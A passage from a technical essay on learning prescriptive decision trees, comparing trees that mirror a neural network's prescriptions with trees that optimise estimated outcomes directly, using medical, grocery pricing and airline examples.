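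A policy that prescribes observation for everyone has an estimated death rate of 0.40. Its estimated improvement is therefore (0.475 − 0.40) / 0.475, or 16%, even though the treatments are equally good. If the model had predicted 0.50 for angioembolization instead, the baseline would be 0.325, and the same policy would seem to raise mortality by 23%.

For people with the same features, the baseline is wrong by the sum over treatments of (1 − p) × (true risk − predicted risk), where p is the probability of getting the treatment. Correct risk predictions remove this error, but correct treatment probabilities alone do not, so the baseline is not doubly robust. Using the average recorded outcome as the baseline avoids the problem, because it measures what happened under actual care without needing a model.

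The size of this error in the real data is unknown. It affects the headline improvements but matters much less for the comparison between tree and network, because both have the same baseline. On the 2026 figures for spleen injuries, the network's improvement of 13.52% leaves 86.48% of the baseline death rate, and the tree's 9.47% leaves 90.53%. The baseline cancels out of the ratio, so the tree's estimated death rate is 90.53 / 86.48 = 1.047 times the network's, or about 4.7% higher. On the figures from the same year, the tree's prescriptions lead to 0.3% fewer deaths than the network's for the balloon, and average A1C is 0.1% higher.

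The share of the gain that the tree keeps is more sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the spleen baseline were 5% too high, the true improvements would be 9.2% for the network and 4.9% for the tree, so the tree would keep 54% of the gain instead of 70%.

### The doubled strawberry revenue

The strawberry policies more than double revenue according to the score, which would be an extraordinary gain from changing one price. A footnote in the preprint gives this score its own formula, which compares estimated revenue at the prescribed prices with observed revenue at the actual prices. Because only the first figure is a model estimate, any tendency of the model to overestimate purchases counts as a gain from the policy.

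The preprint's figures on price changes give a reason to suspect this. On average, the networks' prices differ from the actual ones by 1.44, presumably in dollars. If actual prices were also between $2 and $5, the average price could rise by at most 72%, from $2.00 to $3.44. If households bought just as often and the increases fell evenly on likely and unlikely buyers, revenue would also rise by at most 72%. The policy trees changed prices by 1.02 on average, which under the same assumptions limits the revenue gain to 51%, but their score is 106.58%.

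Good targeting could make up the difference. A policy could charge $5 to the households most likely to buy anyway and win new buyers with a price of $2. The published mirrored tree does something like this, setting low prices for poorer households and high prices for more financially stable ones. But all five methods score between 94% and 111% although they set quite different prices, and a model that overestimates purchases would raise all five scores.

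An analyst could check whether the doubling comes from an overall bias in the model by using the model to estimate revenue at the actual prices. If the estimate matches the observed revenue, there is no such bias. If the estimate is, for example, 50% too high, and the model overestimates purchases at the prescribed prices to the same extent, the network's true gain is 41% and the tree's is 40%. The tree still keeps almost all of the gain. Its estimated revenue is 0.3% below the network's, and that figure doesn't depend on the baseline.

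### How far the prescriptions depart from practice

Bertsimas and colleagues also measured the average distance between the treatments prescribed and the treatments given. For a choice between two options, this is the share of people whose treatment would change. For the spleen, it counts steps in severity, and for diabetes it adds up the differences in units of the three kinds of drug:

| Decision | Network | Mirrored tree | Policy tree |
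|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes drugs | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Strawberry price | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| Spleen treatment | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Aortic balloon | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Heart valve | 0.46 | 0.43 | not reported |
| Heart valve, with notes | 0.61 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Liver surgery | 0.36 | 0.34 | not reported |
| Liver surgery, with notes | 0.38 | 0.31 | not reported |

The networks depart from practice 31–41% further than the policy trees on three of the four tabular datasets, although Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that the networks' distances from practice are comparable to those of other methods. They had expected the networks to depart further because the networks performed better. On the spleen data, the mirrored trees depart further from practice than the policy trees and also have worse estimated outcomes.

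A spleen patient whose treatment changes moves by one or two steps, so a distance of 0.52 means that the networks would change treatment for between 26% and 52% of patients. This share affects how far the estimates can be trusted, because the doubly robust method can correct a prediction with a patient's recorded outcome only if the policy keeps the treatment that patient received. A policy that changes more treatments therefore has fewer of its predictions corrected.

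The valve networks with notes would switch 61% of patients to the other valve, and their mirrored trees would switch 65%. Choosing at random would switch about 50%, so doctors' choices in these data match the networks' recommendations slightly less often than random choices would. Doctors may in fact tend to pick the valve that makes a pacemaker more likely. But the networks' recommendations take only pacemaker risk into account, while doctors also weigh how well each valve fits the patient's anatomy and which one they have more experience with. *Towards Optimal Valve Prescription for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR) Surgery* (2025), a separate study of the same choice, uses a policy tree instead of a network.

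A hospital that finds such changes too drastic can limit them. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each changed treatment to the network's objective, or accepting only networks that make fewer than a chosen number of changes on the validation records. Both limits apply only to the network, so the mirrored tree can still add changes of its own wherever it disagrees with the network, as the valve trees with notes seem to have done. If the tree will replace the network, the hospital needs to count the tree's changes separately.

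## Copying choices compared with optimising outcomes

An algorithm that trains a tree to copy a network counts how often the two disagree, but a shop cares about revenue and a hospital about deaths. In *Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization*, Biggs, Sun and Ettl (2021) argue that copying can therefore produce very poor results, and give a small pricing example.

Suppose half of a shop's customers will pay up to 10 for a product, and the other half will pay up to 12. A perfect teacher policy charges each customer the most they will pay and earns 11 per customer on average. A tree with no splits can set only one price for everyone. Fitting that tree to the teacher's prices by least squares gives their average, 11. Half of the customers refuse to pay that much, so revenue is 5.50 per customer. A price of 10 would sell to everyone and earn 10 per customer.

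The loss can be even larger when the customers are more alike. If the limits were 10 and 10.02, the fitted price of 10.01 would earn about 5 per customer, about half of what a price of 10 would earn.

A mirrored tree would never prescribe 11, because it treats prices as separate classes and gives each leaf the most common one. But it can still choose badly. Suppose 51% of customers will pay up to 12 and 49% up to 10:

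| | Price of 12 for everyone | Price of 10 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the teacher | 51% | 49% |
| Revenue per customer | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Revenue lost compared with the teacher | 4.90 | 1.02 |

The copying algorithm picks 12 because that price matches the teacher's choice slightly more often. Charging 12 to a customer who would pay 10 loses the whole sale, while charging 10 to a customer who would pay 12 loses only 2. A price of 12 is therefore better only if more than five sixths of customers will pay it. Copying chooses the wrong price whenever that share is between a half and five sixths.

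The problem arises only when a leaf contains customers with different labels. If the tree could separate the two kinds of customer with one split, it would reproduce the teacher's prices with no loss in outcome.

### A tree that maximises predicted revenue

Biggs and colleagues propose a tree that uses the teacher differently. Their teacher is a demand model, which estimates the probability f(x, p) that a customer with features x buys at price p. For a group of customers S, the best single price earns

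R(S) = max over p of Σᵢ p × f(xᵢ, p)

At each step, the algorithm picks the split that maximises R(left group) + R(right group), and each leaf gets the price that maximises its predicted revenue. The result is a greedily grown policy tree, trained on an outcome matrix filled with the demand model's predictions. Biggs and colleagues call it a student prescriptive tree, although it doesn't copy the teacher's prices.

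They tested it in six simulated markets, where they could calculate the true revenue of any policy. The figures below are average revenues over trees of depth 1 to 5, each trained on 5,000 records:

| Simulated market | Best possible | Student tree | Causal trees | Personalization tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear demand, past prices unrelated to features | 3.28 | 3.19 | 3.13 | 3.07 |
| Twenty features, of which five matter | 2.94 | 2.14 | 1.70 | 1.75 |
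| Price sensitivity changes in steps with one feature | 3.42 | 3.34 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| Price sensitivity changes in steps with two features | 3.49 | 3.36 | 3.24 | 3.13 |
| Linear demand, past prices related to features | 3.35 | 3.26 | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Two features interact non-linearly | 2.58 | 2.40 | 2.12 | 2.01 |

The student tree earns 93–98% of the best possible revenue in five markets and 73% in the one with twenty features. The two competing methods estimate outcomes inside the tree, from the few customers in each leaf who got each price. The table therefore supports estimating outcomes with a separate model before building the tree. It doesn't compare optimising with copying, because neither competing method copies a teacher's prices.

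In a more relevant test in the supplement, Biggs and colleagues trained a tree to copy the demand model's predictions, not its prescriptions, then chose the best prices according to that tree. In the market with two stepped features, this tree's revenue was 1.85 at depth 1, 2.44 at depth 3 and 3.04 at depth 10, while the student tree earned about 3.4 at depth 3. They suggest that a tree copying demand splits customers by how likely they are to buy, when it should split them by which price suits them best. This result isn't evidence against mirrored trees, which copy the prescriptions. Their case against copying prices rests on the constructed example.

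On grocery data, the student tree raised predicted revenue by 67% for strawberries and 22% for milk, at a suitably chosen depth. A separate model, trained on the other half of the data, made these predictions. But shoppers bought strawberries on only 3,373 of 102,080 trips, and the data has no strawberry price for the other trips. Biggs and colleagues' rule for filling in the missing prices was right 83% of the time. If that rate applies to all trips without a purchase, about 17,000 of them have the wrong price.

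The third application was pricing first-class tickets at a large airline. The teacher used 65 features, but the airline had to publish its pricing rules through an industry clearing house, so each route's tree used only six. These were how early the customer booked, the seats left in each of two cabins, whether the trip was a return, whether it included a Saturday night, and the length of the flight. Trees of depth 3 or 4 gave higher predicted revenue than the existing prices, though Biggs and colleagues show the size of the gain only in a chart.

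Copying would be risky here because a network with access to all 65 features can prescribe different prices for two tickets that have the same values on the six features the tree uses. No tree limited to those six features, however deep, could then match the network, and some leaves would have to mix labels, as in the example with prices of 10 and 12. A tree trained on predicted revenue can take into account how much revenue depends on the price chosen in each leaf.

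### Errors weighted by their cost

Amram and colleagues use the same objective as Biggs and colleagues but replace the greedy algorithm with the local search described earlier. Whenever the search changes the tree's questions, it assigns each leaf the treatment with the best total in the outcome matrix over the people in that leaf.

On the strawberry data, their policy trees raised estimated revenue by 77.1%, compared with 65.9% for greedy trees trained on the same estimates. Trees that estimated outcomes and chose prices in a single step managed 61.5%. (Policy trees in the later study by Bertsimas and colleagues scored 106.58% on data from the same grocer, so these percentages are comparable only within a study.)

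A policy tree solves a classification problem in which some errors cost more than others. To see this, subtract the best entry in each row of the outcome matrix from the whole row. For the four patients, this gives:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Patient 2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Patient 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Patient 4 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |
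| Total | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Each zero marks a patient's best treatment, which acts as the correct label. The other entries show how much worse each alternative is for that patient. The subtraction lowers every policy's total by the same 1.86, so the best tree doesn't change, and treatment 3 is still the best single choice.

With two treatments, the penalties for choosing each one reduce to a single weight per patient. *Towards Optimal Valve Prescription for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR) Surgery* trains a policy tree to choose between the Edwards Sapien and Medtronic Evolut valves. Each patient's weight is the difference between the estimated outcomes for the two valves, so patients with equal estimates have no influence on the tree.

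Amram and colleagues point out that ordinary classification is the special case of policy-tree learning in which every error has a penalty of 1. An analyst could therefore produce a mirrored tree with policy-tree software by entering a penalty of 0 for the network's prescription and 1 for every other treatment.

A natural compromise is to keep copying the network but weight each disagreement by its effect on the estimated outcome. The cost of giving person i treatment t would be

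Γ(i, t) − Γ(i, network's treatment)

The sum of these costs is the tree's total outcome minus the network's. The network's total is the same for every tree, so the tree with the lowest total cost is the best policy tree. The network therefore has no influence on the result if the costs come from the outcome matrix and can be negative where the network is wrong.

Cost-weighted copying makes more sense when there is no outcome matrix and the teacher has to supply the costs. This is common in games and robot control, where each action affects the situations that follow. VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, copies a network into a tree in such settings. The network estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. VIPER samples training situations with probability proportional to the difference in value between the best and worst actions. A situation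 where a mistake could lose the game therefore appears in the training data more often than one where every action works equally well. VIPER also collects situations that the tree gets into, because the tree's early mistakes can lead to situations that the network would have avoided.

VIPER gives a situation the same weight whichever wrong action the tree takes. This makes no difference with two actions, but it can with three. Weighting the four patients this way gives patient 1 a weight of 0.06 and the others 0.09 each. Giving everyone treatment 2 then produces a weighted error of 0.09, from patient 3, while giving everyone treatment 3 produces 0.24. The weighted copy chooses treatment 2, although treatment 3 has the better total outcome. For example, giving patient 4 treatment 3 adds 0.09 to the weighted error, but the actual loss is 0.01.

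### How much difference the costs make

*Policy Trees for Prediction* (Bertsimas and Peroni, 2024) compares two ways of training a tree to choose which of several prediction models to use for each case. One tree learns from labels that give the best model for each case, and the other minimises the total error. The training cases come with the true answers, so the analyst can calculate every model's error on every case without estimating unobserved outcomes.

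In one experiment, the task was to predict how far a projectile travels. The trees could choose a physics formula that ignores air resistance, a formula that gives an upper limit on the distance, or a small neural network. The formulas were very accurate in some conditions and terrible in others. The mean squared errors on new cases were:

| Maximum depth | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained on errors |
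|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,344 | 183 |
| 3 | 317 | 166 |
| 4 | 216 | 163 |
| 5 | 171 | 156 |

Using the neural network every time gives an error of 241. The depth-2 tree trained on labels has an error over 300 times as large, mostly because of one leaf. That leaf contains 2,805 of the roughly 5,000 cases used to fit the tree, and the upper-limit formula is the best model for 1,664 of them. The tree therefore prescribes that formula for the whole leaf, where the formula's average error is 135,198, compared with 220 for the neural network.

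The comparison puts the label tree at some disadvantage, because Bertsimas and Peroni grew it greedily and optimised the other tree jointly. But the search didn't cause the error in that leaf. Changing the leaf's prescription to the neural network would remove nearly all of the error without changing the tree's splits.

The same repair works for any tree fitted to a network's prescriptions. The analyst can keep the tree's splits and give each leaf the treatment with the best total in the outcome matrix for the records in that leaf. This takes almost no computation and can't worsen the estimated outcome on the training records. In the pricing example, it changes the price from 12 to 10. The tree would then agree with the network less often, which matters if doctors are using it to explain the network's prescriptions.

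Bertsimas and Peroni also prove a limit on how much labels can lose. With m options, the most common label in a leaf is right for at least 1/m of the people there. The tree therefore gets at most (m − 1)/m of all people wrong, and none of those errors can cost more than the largest difference between two options for one person. For two prices and a largest difference of 10, the limit is 5 per customer. The example with 51% of customers willing to pay 12 loses 3.88 compared with the best single price. (For a mirrored tree, the labels are the network's choices, so the same argument limits its loss compared with the network.)

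The losses from copying choices are small when the options are similar. In Bertsimas and Peroni's experiment on film reviews, the tree trained on labels classified 92.78% correctly and the one trained on errors 93.53%. The mean squared error for predicting concrete strength was 39.57 with labels and 36.13 with errors. The projectile results also converge as the trees get deeper and separate the cases better. Most medical choices probably resemble these examples more than the depth-2 projectile tree, but the choice of a rare treatment that saves some patients and kills others would not.

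### Why a policy tree wins on the training data

Suppose an exact solver finds the policy tree with the best total on the training half's outcome matrix among all trees of a given size. A mirrored tree of that size is one of the candidates, so its total on that matrix can't be better than the policy tree's, however good the network is.

This guarantee requires both trees to have the same features, possible thresholds, size limits and scoring matrix. It also requires an exact search for the policy tree, so a policy tree from a local search has no such guarantee. Neither does one that a penalty α has pruned to fewer leaves than the mirrored tree.

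The argument applies only to estimated outcomes on the training records. Jo and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the tree from their exact method converges to an optimal policy for people outside the data as the number of records grows without limit. Copying should therefore have no advantage in outcomes when there is enough data and an exact solver.

On three of four tabular datasets, the mirrored trees of Bertsimas and colleagues had slightly better estimated outcomes on new records than policy trees did. This lead may be partly chance, but if it is real, it has several possible explanations.

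### Why a copy may still win on new records

One possibility is that the network smooths out noise. Patients like those in the earlier example have a true risk of death of 0.30 under angioembolization and a one-in-four chance of getting it. Their doubly robust entries are 3.10, −0.90 or 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.92. In a group of 40 such patients, the average entry has a standard error of about 0.145. One or two in 100 such groups would have an average near zero by chance, making the procedure look almost free of risk. A policy-tree search that tries thousands of splits is likely to find such groups and prescribe angioembolization for them.

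The network trains on the same entries, but early stopping and the penalty on large weights can plausibly keep it from fitting every fluctuation, which would give the tree labels that reflect broader patterns. But a policy tree also smooths, because each leaf pools its patients' entries. A depth-7 tree fitted to the 15,300 spleen patients would average about 120 patients per leaf.

The simulations by Biggs and colleagues show that a tree can smooth out noise without copying the teacher's choices. In the market with two stepped features, student trees with about 25 leaves earned 3.39 on average, while the teacher's best price for each customer earned 3.37. With about five leaves, the trees earned 3.37 and the teacher 3.39. The teacher's score also varied by 0.02 between sets of simulations, so the trees and the teacher did equally well, and direct optimisation lost almost nothing to noise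 in the teacher's estimates.

The pattern across the real datasets doesn't fit the smoothing explanation well either. If smoothing were the main advantage of copying, the mirrored trees should do better where the matrix entries are noisier. But they came out ahead on the strawberry data, where the matrix contains a model's predictions without the large corrections that make doubly robust entries noisy. They lost clearly on the spleen data, where weak overlap should make the entries especially noisy.

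Better estimates can also reduce noise without a network. Amram and colleagues compared two models in their diabetes experiments. One treats 13 drug combinations as unrelated, while the other takes the doses as inputs, so that similar combinations share data. Policy trees based on the second model did about as well with 1,000 training records as with 50,000.

Imperfect search could also explain the mirrored trees' lead. Local search can stop at a poor tree, and it may do so more often with one objective than the other. On the strawberry data, the policy trees of Amram and colleagues produced 6.7% more estimated revenue than greedy trees trained on the same matrix, and this difference was due entirely to the search. The mirrored trees of Bertsimas and colleagues produced only 1.8% more than their policy trees, so a fairly small search failure could explain the lead.

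An analyst can test this explanation by scoring both trees, at the same size, on the training matrix. If the mirrored tree has the better total, the policy tree's search must have missed a better tree. If the policy tree scores better on the training records but worse on new ones, it has fitted noise. The analyst can also start the policy tree's search from the mirrored tree, so that the result can't be worse than the mirrored tree on the search's own objective.

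The third possibility is tuning. An analyst chooses the size of a mirrored tree by its agreement with the network on validation records, and the size of a policy tree by its estimated outcomes on those records. The outcome estimates are noisy. Suppose two policy trees disagree about 270 of the 2,700 spleen patients in the validation set, with one prescribing angioembolization and the other observation. If these patients are like those above, and three quarters of them were only observed, the estimated difference in mortality between the trees has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If one tree would save five more lives per 1,000 patients, the other would still look better on the validation set about one time in five.

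Agreement has no such noise, because the analyst knows exactly what the network prescribes for each patient. Copying may therefore lead to a better choice of tree size even if the labels are no better. The published averages can't separate these explanations, but fitting both kinds of tree at several fixed depths, without pruning, would show how much of the difference comes from tuning.

### Optimising under business rules

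Direct optimisation also helps when a policy must obey an organisation's rules, because a tree that copies a network can break rules that the network obeys. In *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*, Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (2026) build such rules into the search for the tree. They used the method to price seat upgrades at a major airline.

COAT treats a tree as a list of complete rules, one per leaf. A rule might set a markup of $80 for morning flights on a certain route, booked less than a week ahead. Each possible rule j has a reward rⱼ, the total estimated revenue from the bookings it covers. Let zⱼ be 1 if the tree includes the rule, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the rule covers booking i. The problem is to

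maximise Σⱼ rⱼ zⱼ

so that Σⱼ aᵢⱼ zⱼ = 1 for every booking i, and Σⱼ zⱼ ≤ the maximum number of rules

The first condition ensures that exactly one rule covers each booking. There are too many possible rules to list. If there are 20 possible prices and five features, and a rule can either ignore each feature or require one of its ten values, there are 11⁵ × 20, or about 3.2 million, possible rules.

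The solver therefore starts with a few rules and adds more, a method called column generation. It first solves a version of the problem that allows fractions of rules. The solution assigns a value to covering each booking and a value to using one of the limited number of rules. A new rule is worth adding if its reward exceeds the total value of the bookings it covers plus the value of using one rule. When no such rule is left, the solver requires whole rules and picks the best combination from its list. The best tree could still need a rule that isn't on the list, unless the solver keeps generating rules during this last step.

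COAT also merges bookings that are identical in the features the tree may use, much as Tu and Fan merge duplicate records, and adds up their estimated revenues at each price. These sums keep the information that copying choices would discard, because bookings with different best prices contribute their full gains and losses.

The airline allowed at most 50 rules per market. Prices had to rise as departure approached, and two one-way upgrades couldn't cost less than a return upgrade. The predicted share of customers buying upgrades had to stay close to its historical level. Other constraints limited how often the new prices could be above or below the old ones. The solver enforces constraints on a single leaf, such as a ban on certain combinations of features, by discarding candidates as it builds them. Constraints on the whole tree become extra conditions in the optimisation.

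The estimates came from about 43 million transactions between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Drissi and colleagues used doubly robust estimates where they could. The airline also wanted to try prices it had never charged, and for those they relied on the outcome model alone, because the doubly robust correction divides by a price's probability in the past data, which was zero. They also adjusted some predictions that showed demand rising with price.

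### The airline pilot

The pilot's result is the only one for real data in this section that is based on money customers paid. The pilot began in 2023 and ran for 17 weeks in 12 markets, with prices updated weekly. The airline ruled out randomising prices among similar customers for legal and ethical reasons, so it compared these markets with 30 others that kept the old pricing. The pilot therefore tested COAT against the airline's existing pricing, not against a tree copied from a network.

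Drissi and colleagues used the synthetic control method. They took a weighted average of the control markets, choosing nonnegative weights that added up to 1 and made the average match the test markets as closely as possible during the nine weeks before the pilot. They then used this average to estimate what the test markets would have earned under the old prices. A simple average of the control markets fitted the earlier weeks less well and would have made the gain look larger.

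Upgrade revenue per booking averaged 6.9% above the synthetic control over the 17 weeks. The gain was 0.5% in the first six weeks and 8.9% in the other eleven. Drissi and colleagues attribute the increase to weekly retraining and new price points, which gave the model more varied data. But averaging the two gains, weighted by number of weeks, gives 5.9%, not the reported 6.9%.

In the secondary results, revenue per upgrade rose by 16.4%, while the share of customers buying upgrades changed by −0.6%. If both were relative changes, revenue per booking would have risen by almost 16%. The figures would fit a 6.9% gain if the share fell by 0.6 percentage points from a little over 7%, a relative fall of about 8%. In that case, the airline sold noticeably fewer upgrades at higher prices. It welcomed the reduction because it could give more unsold seats to loyal customers.

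To check whether the gain could be due to chance, Drissi and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the 30 control markets as if it had been in the pilot. They then divided the size of the gap after the start date by its size before. The ratio was 11.0 for the test markets, the highest of all 31. If all 31 were equally likely to rank first, the chance of the test markets doing so would be 1 in 31, or 3.2%.

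That result only just passes the usual 5% threshold, and one control market, where nothing had changed, had a ratio of 10.4. The comparison may also favour the test markets because the analysis treats them as a single group. A weighted average of 30 markets can usually match the average of 12 markets more closely than one unusual market. A close match makes the earlier gap small, which makes the ratio large even if the new prices have no effect.

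The airline planned a 12-week pilot and extended it by five weeks because the early results were encouraging. Extending a trial when it is going well tends to exaggerate the gain, and Drissi and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the planned 12 weeks. The airline had set a 2–3% increase as its threshold for success, and it kept using the system after the pilot.

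## How tree size limits fidelity and readability

The mirrored trees described so far only approximate their networks. A large enough tree can reproduce many networks exactly, but it may be far too large to read.

### Converting a network into a tree

The exact conversion works for networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive output, the whole network is a linear formula. The points where units switch form flat boundaries that divide the possible inputs into regions called polyhedra. Within each polyhedron, the treatments' scores are linear, so the boundaries between treatments are also flat.

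Sun and Tsiourvas (2023), in *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks*, use this property to turn a network into a tree with oblique splits, which are questions about a weighted sum of features. Their network predicts an outcome for each treatment and prescribes the one with the lowest prediction. In their small example, a patient has two features, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1. The network has two units:

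a = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

b = max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0)

The predicted outcome is −0.5a + 2b for treatment A and 0.5a − b for treatment B, so the network prescribes A when a > 3b. An equivalent tree first checks whether x₁ > x₂. If not, a is zero and the patient gets B. If so, the tree checks whether x₁ + x₂ > 0.5. If not, b is zero and the patient gets A. Otherwise, a and b are both positive, and the condition a > 3b simplifies to 2x₁ + 4x₂ < 1.5. The third and last split tests this condition, and the patient gets A if it holds and B if it doesn't. This tree has four leaves and prescribes the same treatment as the network for every possible patient, including patients unlike any in the records.

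In general, the tree needs one level for each unit, to establish whether it is on, and one level for each pair of treatments, to establish which has the better score. With N units and K treatments, the depth is

N + K(K − 1)/2

Five units and three treatments give a depth of 5 + 3 = 8, which allows up to 256 leaves. Many of those leaves are unreachable. For example, no patient can have a better score for treatment 1 than for treatment 2, for 2 than for 3, and for 3 than for 1.

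Sun and Tsiourvas shrink the tree further by removing units that are off for every training record and simplifying away those that are always on. The smaller tree is certain to match the network only for patients whose data leave those units in the same state as in training.

The conversion would also work for the networks of Bertsimas and colleagues if those networks use ReLU, because softmax doesn't change which treatment has the highest score.

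### Five leaves for warfarin

Sun and Tsiourvas tested their method on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. The dataset has 4,416 patients whose doctors had already found the correct dose by trial and adjustment. The task is to choose a low (up to 21 mg a week), medium or high (49 mg or more a week) dose for each patient.

To imitate observational data, Sun and Tsiourvas gave each patient a dose at random, with probabilities that depended on body mass index (BMI). The algorithms could learn only whether that one dose was correct. Since the correct dose is known for everyone, the evaluation needs no outcome matrix:

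| Model | Correct doses |
|---|---|
| Network with five layers of 100 units | 68.27% |
| Sparse network with five units, converted into a tree with five leaves | 64.48% |
| Directly trained tree with single-feature splits | 63.57% |
| Directly trained tree with oblique splits | 65.04% |

The large network does almost as well as the best classifier trained on everyone's correct dose, which gets 69.11% right. But the formula gives its tree a depth of 503. The network divides the inputs into about 3,000 regions. That is far below the theoretical maximum of around 10^400, but with 4,416 patients it is still one region for every 1.5 patients, so a list of one rule per region doesn't explain much.

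To get a readable tree, Sun and Tsiourvas trained a separate network with only five units and limited each unit to one feature. The resulting tree relies mainly on variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, and on whether the patient has had a clot in the lung. It gets about 38 more doses wrong per 1,000 patients than the large network does. The extra errors come from training such a small network, since converting it to a tree adds no errors.

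Sun and Tsiourvas's oblique tree got more doses right than their small network, although they describe the network as significantly more accurate than single trees. The small network's lead over the single-feature tree is 0.91 percentage points, less than that tree's standard deviation of 1.23 across ten runs. On these data, a tree converted from a small network is about as accurate as one trained directly. Networks are faster to train, though. The large one took about 8 seconds, compared with 31.6 minutes for the oblique tree.

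The accuracy gap between networks and trees depends heavily on the problem. In six simulated problems, the large network's lead over the best directly trained tree ranged from zero, where both were always right, to 27 percentage points.

Exact conversion also preserves any rules built into the network. Sun and Tsiourvas added a rule that patients with a BMI over 30 must not get the low dose. They did this by adding 1,000 to the predicted outcome of the forbidden dose, so that the network never chooses it. The converted tree then contains this question, in which each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

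1,000 × (BMI over 30) − 0.76 × (VKORC1 variant A/A) ≥ −0.16

Anyone with a BMI over 30 passes and gets the medium dose. Among the others, a patient with the A/A variant scores −0.76, fails and gets the low dose, while a patient without it scores 0, passes and gets the medium dose. This obscure-looking formula amounts to two plain questions because it combines only two yes-or-no features. A weighted sum of ten measurements couldn't be translated this way. The rule lowered accuracy only slightly, to 64.33%.

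### What each level can achieve

Single-feature splits are easier to read than oblique ones, but they can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a network treats everyone whose first feature is greater than the second. One oblique split reproduces this policy. A tree with single-feature splits can cut the first feature into m equal bands, then split each band once on the second feature. This tree has 2m leaves and disagrees with the network on 1/(4m) of people. With eight leaves the error is 6.3%, with 32 it is 1.6%, and with 128, the most that depth 7 allows, it is 0.4%.

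More features make the problem much harder. Biggs and colleagues prove a bound on how much expected revenue a pricing tree has to lose compared with the best possible personalised prices. For a tree of depth k and d features, all scaled to between 0 and 1, the loss from the tree's limited depth is at most

2 × 2^(−k/d) × L√d

A second term covers errors in the demand model. L is the maximum rate at which expected revenue at a fixed price can change with a customer's features.

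The formula depends on how far apart two customers in the same leaf can be. If k is a multiple of d, the tree can halve the range of every feature k/d times, so two customers in the same leaf are at most √d × 2^(−k/d) apart. Suppose everyone in the leaf gets the price that is best for customer A. Customer B's best revenue can exceed A's by at most L times the distance between them, and the shared price can earn less from B than from A by at most the same amount. The formula has a factor of 2 because these two differences add up.

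| Features | Depth | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.71L |
| 20 | 0 | 8.9L |
| 20 | 7 | 7.0L |
| 20 | 74 | 0.69L |

The bound on this loss falls more slowly with depth when there are more features. With two features, two more levels halve it, which fits Biggs and colleagues' description of the loss as falling rapidly with depth. Halving it takes 20 more levels with 20 features. If L were $1, a depth-7 tree with 20 features would be guaranteed to lose no more than $7 per shopping trip. That guarantee is uninformative because a trip can bring in at most $5 from strawberries.

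The bound describes the worst case, in which every feature matters. If only two of the 20 features affect revenue, a tree doesn't need to split on the rest, and the two-feature bound applies. A shallow tree can therefore be nearly as good as a network when the decision depends on only a few features.

### Reading the published trees

The trees that Bertsimas and colleagues publish have a maximum depth of 7, so they can have up to 127 questions and 128 leaves. A doctor answers at most seven questions about a single patient, but understanding the whole policy is harder. For example, finding every group of patients that gets angioembolization means checking every leaf.

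In the diabetes tree, one path to prescribing metformin alone includes the condition that the patient has made at least four visits. The visit count may indicate how long someone has had diabetes or how closely the clinic follows them, but it doesn't measure their health. A doctor can learn from this path that the network's choices vary with the visit count, but not why.

Other questions concern age, body mass index and a feature labelled "kidney_contra", presumably a kidney condition that rules out some drug. In the part of the tree that Bertsimas and colleagues show, every node prescribes one of just two drug combinations.

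Each node also has a percentage, apparently the share of training patients there for whom the network prescribes the treatment shown. The visible values range from 48% to 100%, though some belong to nodes that split further. At a leaf, this share is called purity and measures how often the tree agrees with the network for that group. If a leaf has a purity of 60%, the network prescribes something else for 40% of its patients. A doctor who uses the tree to explain the network needs the leaf's purity more than the overall agreement of 91.5%.

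The grocery tree uses only three prices ($2.00, $2.50 and $5.00) and splits households by features such as home ownership, income and household size. At some splits, the most common price applies to only about 53% of the households, so most of the separation by price has to happen further down the tree. The later splits evidently separate the households well, since grocery trees match their networks on 98% of training records.

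Biggs and colleagues publish a smaller tree for pricing strawberries, with eight segments, fitted to predicted revenue. It sets a price of $1.99 for a single man with an income below $125,000 and $2.99 for an older shopper with children and a higher income. A reader can see that the price depends on sex and family status, and can ask a lawyer whether this is legal.

The heart valve tree is harder to read even where its features have names. Besides age, it splits on the ratio and the difference between the areas of the artificial valve and the patient's own valve opening. Bertsimas and colleagues define the difference using the artificial valve "being implanted". If the records contain the size of the valve the patient eventually received, this feature depends on the decision the tree is supposed to make, and a doctor choosing between two valve models would not yet have a single value to enter.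 A cardiologist can spot this flaw by reading the tree, but the same flaw could go unnoticed in the network.

The splits on numbers derived from the clinical notes, in this tree and in the liver tree, are even harder to interpret, because no phrase in a radiology report corresponds to a value above the threshold. Even in a tree with few leaves, every path through such a split contains a condition that a doctor can't check by hand or dispute.

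Mirrored trees can also be more complicated than the decision requires. The published mirrored tree for the aortic balloon uses the coma score, blood pressure, pulse and whether air has collected around the lung, among other features. The policy tree for the same decision uses only blood pressure and pulse. Bertsimas and colleagues think the extra features may better reflect real practice. But the policy trees did slightly better on estimated mortality in the same preprint, so there is no evidence that the extra features reduced deaths.

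### Agreement and the number of leaves

Studies of control systems have measured how agreement changes with size. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied networks that steer small teams of simulated drones. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves in one of four directions. Agreement on held-out situations rose with depth:

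| Maximum depth | Agreement | Leaves per tree |
|---|---|---|
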